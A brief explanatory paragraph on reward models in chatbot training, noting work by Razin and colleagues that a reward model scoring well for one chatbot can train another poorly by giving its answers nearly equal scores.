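How much the scores vary depends on both the chatbot and the reward model. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that works well for one chatbot can train another poorly, because it may give nearly equal scores to most of the second chatbot's answers. A developer who picks the most accurate reward model from a public ranking therefore still has to try it on the chatbot it will train.
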